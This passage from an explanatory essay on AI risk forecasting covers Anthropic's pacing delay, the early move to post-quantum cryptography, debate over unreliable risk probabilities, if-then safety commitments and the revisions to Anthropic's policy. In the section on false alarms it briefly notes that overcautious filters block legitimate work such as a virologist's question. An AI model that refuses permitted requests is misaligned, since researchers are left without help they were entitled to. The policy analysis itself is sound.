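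Several critics consider these steps far too small. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks that making advanced AI safe would take many years of slower development, which would require an agreement with China. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Amodei's strategy makes sense only if good engineering and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

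Much of this disagreement is about the lead time for the missing safeguard, not the forecast. If the safeguard takes six weeks, a six-week delay would be enough. If it takes five years, the hypothetical developer would almost certainly finish it too late even if it started immediately, because it has a 90% chance of passing its tier within 30 months. In that case, only a much longer delay could help.

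Outsiders also can't tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished the main training of another model and would have spent those weeks refining it anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The independent evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could answer the question better than either commenter, if the company lets them publish their findings.

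### The early switch to new cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward a large security project because of the capabilities of their unreleased models. In a joint statement, the companies reported that researchers at each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies will move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, starting with the most critical ones. These newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses.

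OpenAI and Anthropic see no immediate threat to the public from their nonpublic cryptography research. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, takes their statement as a strong sign that no sudden collapse of cryptography is coming. The decision to hurry depends on a forecast that others will make the same discoveries. The two companies do not say when this will happen, but they warn that American companies are not the only ones doing such research.

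The measured lags of rival models suggest that there may be little time. The companies are keeping the date of their discoveries secret. If it was October 2026 and others are three to seven months behind, those others would find the weaknesses between January and May 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish. An organisation on a schedule of several years would finish years too late.

Secrets that must last make the deadline earlier still. An attacker can copy encrypted data today and decrypt it once a method exists. Michele Mosca, a cryptographer, put this in a simple rule: an organisation is already late if

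years the data must stay secret + years the switch will take > years until someone can break the encryption

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for ten years and needs two years to switch to new encryption. If anyone can break its current encryption within 12 years, the hospital is already late in switching. This was a reason to start early long before AI found any weaknesses, because large quantum computers might arrive within that time.

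This also limits the harm from a false alarm. Most organisations would have had to switch eventually, so they would only have done the work sooner and in more of a hurry. Even if no attacker exploits the weaknesses, the new systems will protect against quantum computers. That may help explain why industry resisted the advice so little. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the US government's call for a faster switch. The statement came three days before the two developers explained their part in it.

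It is too early to know whether the forecast was right, and this may remain unclear if organisations switch in time and no attack follows. In that case, some people will conclude that the danger was never serious.

### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a well-known case against basing policy on such forecasts in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They consider three ways to estimate the probability of extinction from AI. Insurers count past events, but there are no past cases of AI causing human extinction. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from the laws of physics, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they think looks more scientific than it is when expressed as a number.

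Forecasters with a good record on other questions, such as elections, may still be wrong by a factor of 100 about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. If the loss is human extinction, the cost-loss rule can justify almost any measure, however weak the evidence. They still favour government policies that are worthwhile across a wide range of estimates, even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

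In the biological forecasts, a quarter of the panel put the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. If an outbreak would do $1 trillion of damage and a policy would halve the risk, the policy is worth $25 million a year by the lower estimate and $5 billion by the higher one. Both groups should support the policy if it costs $10 million a year and reject it if it costs $10 billion. Between $25 million and $5 billion, the decision depends on which estimate the government believes, and there is no good way to choose.

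The argument is weaker against forecasts of capabilities over the next year or so. Researchers can compare these with what happened, and have often found that they underestimated the pace of progress, but the errors are small enough to learn from. OpenAI could see that scores on hacking tests were rising fast and that it should prepare, without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. A government could likewise fund better defences for hospitals based on a capability forecast, since those defences would also stop attackers who don't use AI.

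Waiting for better numbers also has risks, as the evidence dilemma in the *International AI Safety Report* shows. Someone can accept this and still doubt that anyone knows the probability of disaster. The report's position is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than it may seem. Bengio and colleagues deliberately make no specific policy recommendations, and they list Kapoor among the report's writers and Narayanan among its senior advisers.

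Supporters of early action often appeal to the precautionary principle, which the EU Code's preamble also invokes. In the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This version fits the cost-loss rule because it covers only cost-effective measures. A stricter version would ban an activity until its developer proves it safe. Such a ban can also cause harm, for example by delaying a medicine that AI would have helped to discover, and the principle alone doesn't show whether that harm is greater than the harm the ban might prevent.

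Laws are the hardest case because they take a long time to have an effect and are difficult to reverse. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. If lawmakers passed a law today to deal with the invented developer's next tier, and it took two years to have an effect, there would be a 75% chance of it being late. Amodei also describes political institutions as very slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Lawmakers have reason to start early because of these delays, but also to wait for better evidence because a bad law is hard to repeal.

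One compromise is to prepare to act without acting yet. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. People who disagree about the risk could support this more easily than a pause, because far less would be lost if the danger never came.

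### Commitments that depend on a measurement

An if-then commitment requires a developer to have certain safeguards if its model can do a certain thing. Because it sets a condition instead of a date, it avoids some of the dispute about timing. Someone who expects the capability next year and someone who expects it in 2040 can accept the same commitment, and the developer doesn't have to pay for the safeguards if the capability never arrives. Anthropic built its original policy on this idea in 2023.

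A forecast is still necessary if the safeguard takes time to build, because the developer has to start work before a model reaches the tier. When a skill grows at a steady rate, the right point to start is

starting point = tier ÷ 2<sup>lead time ÷ doubling time</sup>

If a tier begins at a time horizon of 40 hours and its safeguard takes nine months to prepare, the hypothetical developer should start work when its best model reaches about 16 hours, assuming the horizon doubles every seven months. If it doubles every four months, the developer should start at about 8 hours. Its best model is now at 10 hours, so the developer can wait almost five months at the slower pace but is already late at the faster one. An if-then commitment therefore narrows the disagreement to the speed of progress over the next year, which people can forecast and check more easily than the chance of catastrophe.

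Anthropic's 2025 policy included a checkpoint meant to come long before a model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher. The company would look for a model that could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, and it aimed to have its ASL-3 security in place or nearly so by the time it found one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends similar safety margins for the whole industry because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly. It also recommends that developers specify their safeguards in advance and promise to pause if they can't put them in place.

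A threshold has to be measurable, and in practice it often isn't. Anthropic had hoped that a model passing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, it was unclear whether its models had passed one, and the company was worried enough to add safeguards but not certain enough to convince anyone else.

The other weakness is that the developer can change the commitment. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause training a new model if it matched the capabilities of one that needed ASL-3 security and that security wasn't ready. Version 3.0 dropped the general commitment to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the company's reasons. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, it would fall behind, and less careful developers might take the lead. The company also had a reason not to declare that a model had passed a tier,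 because the consequences were burdensome.

Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, at first criticised the change but came to see it more favourably. They think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company would probably break. Earlier versions also already had an escape clause in case competitors didn't follow similar rules. Anthropic has kept its existing safeguards, including ASL-3 protection for models that reach its chemical and biological tiers. However, the new policy specifies safeguards only one capability level ahead, instead of two. This makes it less useful for starting long projects, such as security against the most capable states, which Anthropic doesn't think it could achieve alone.

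Other developers' commitments are often vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. An if-then commitment does little to resolve disagreements about forecasts if the company can decide afterwards whether its condition was met.

### False alarms and interested forecasters

A developer that follows the cost-loss rule will often act unnecessarily. If a precaution costs a tenth of the harm it would prevent, it is worth taking whenever the chance of needing it is above 10%. When that chance is only slightly higher than 10%, nearly nine in ten of these precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary, even though each was a good decision. A high rate of false alarms therefore doesn't by itself show that the forecasts were bad.

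False alarms still do damage that a developer may leave out of its calculation. A filter that blocks a virologist's legitimate question slows research that could save lives. Security staff who rush to respond to one warning have less time for the next. People also stop listening after several warnings with no visible harm, which makes a later, better-founded warning less useful. Reversible measures help with the first two problems. Publishing the probability behind each warning would help with the third, because readers could check the developer's calibration.

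Developers also have an interest in what they forecast. Predicting a very powerful model can attract investors and make a company look responsible, and strict rules may hurt smaller competitors more. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubts that the company's call for a way to slow AI development is genuine. But, as with the timeline estimates for the EU, developers have reasons to play down a danger too, so it is hard for outsiders to guess which way a forecast is biased.

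A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its beliefs than its announcements are. Rescheduling a security project that would have taken several years, or actually delaying a major training run, is expensive, while public warnings cost much less. Even a sincere company may be wrong, though, and people who work on powerful AI are more likely than most to expect rapid progress.

Outside checks can reduce the problem. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than decisions each company makes as it goes along. Developers could apply the same idea to forecasts by recording their estimates with an outside body before each round of tests, along with what they will do if a model does better than expected. The confidential estimates that the EU's AI Office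 receives are a partial version of this.
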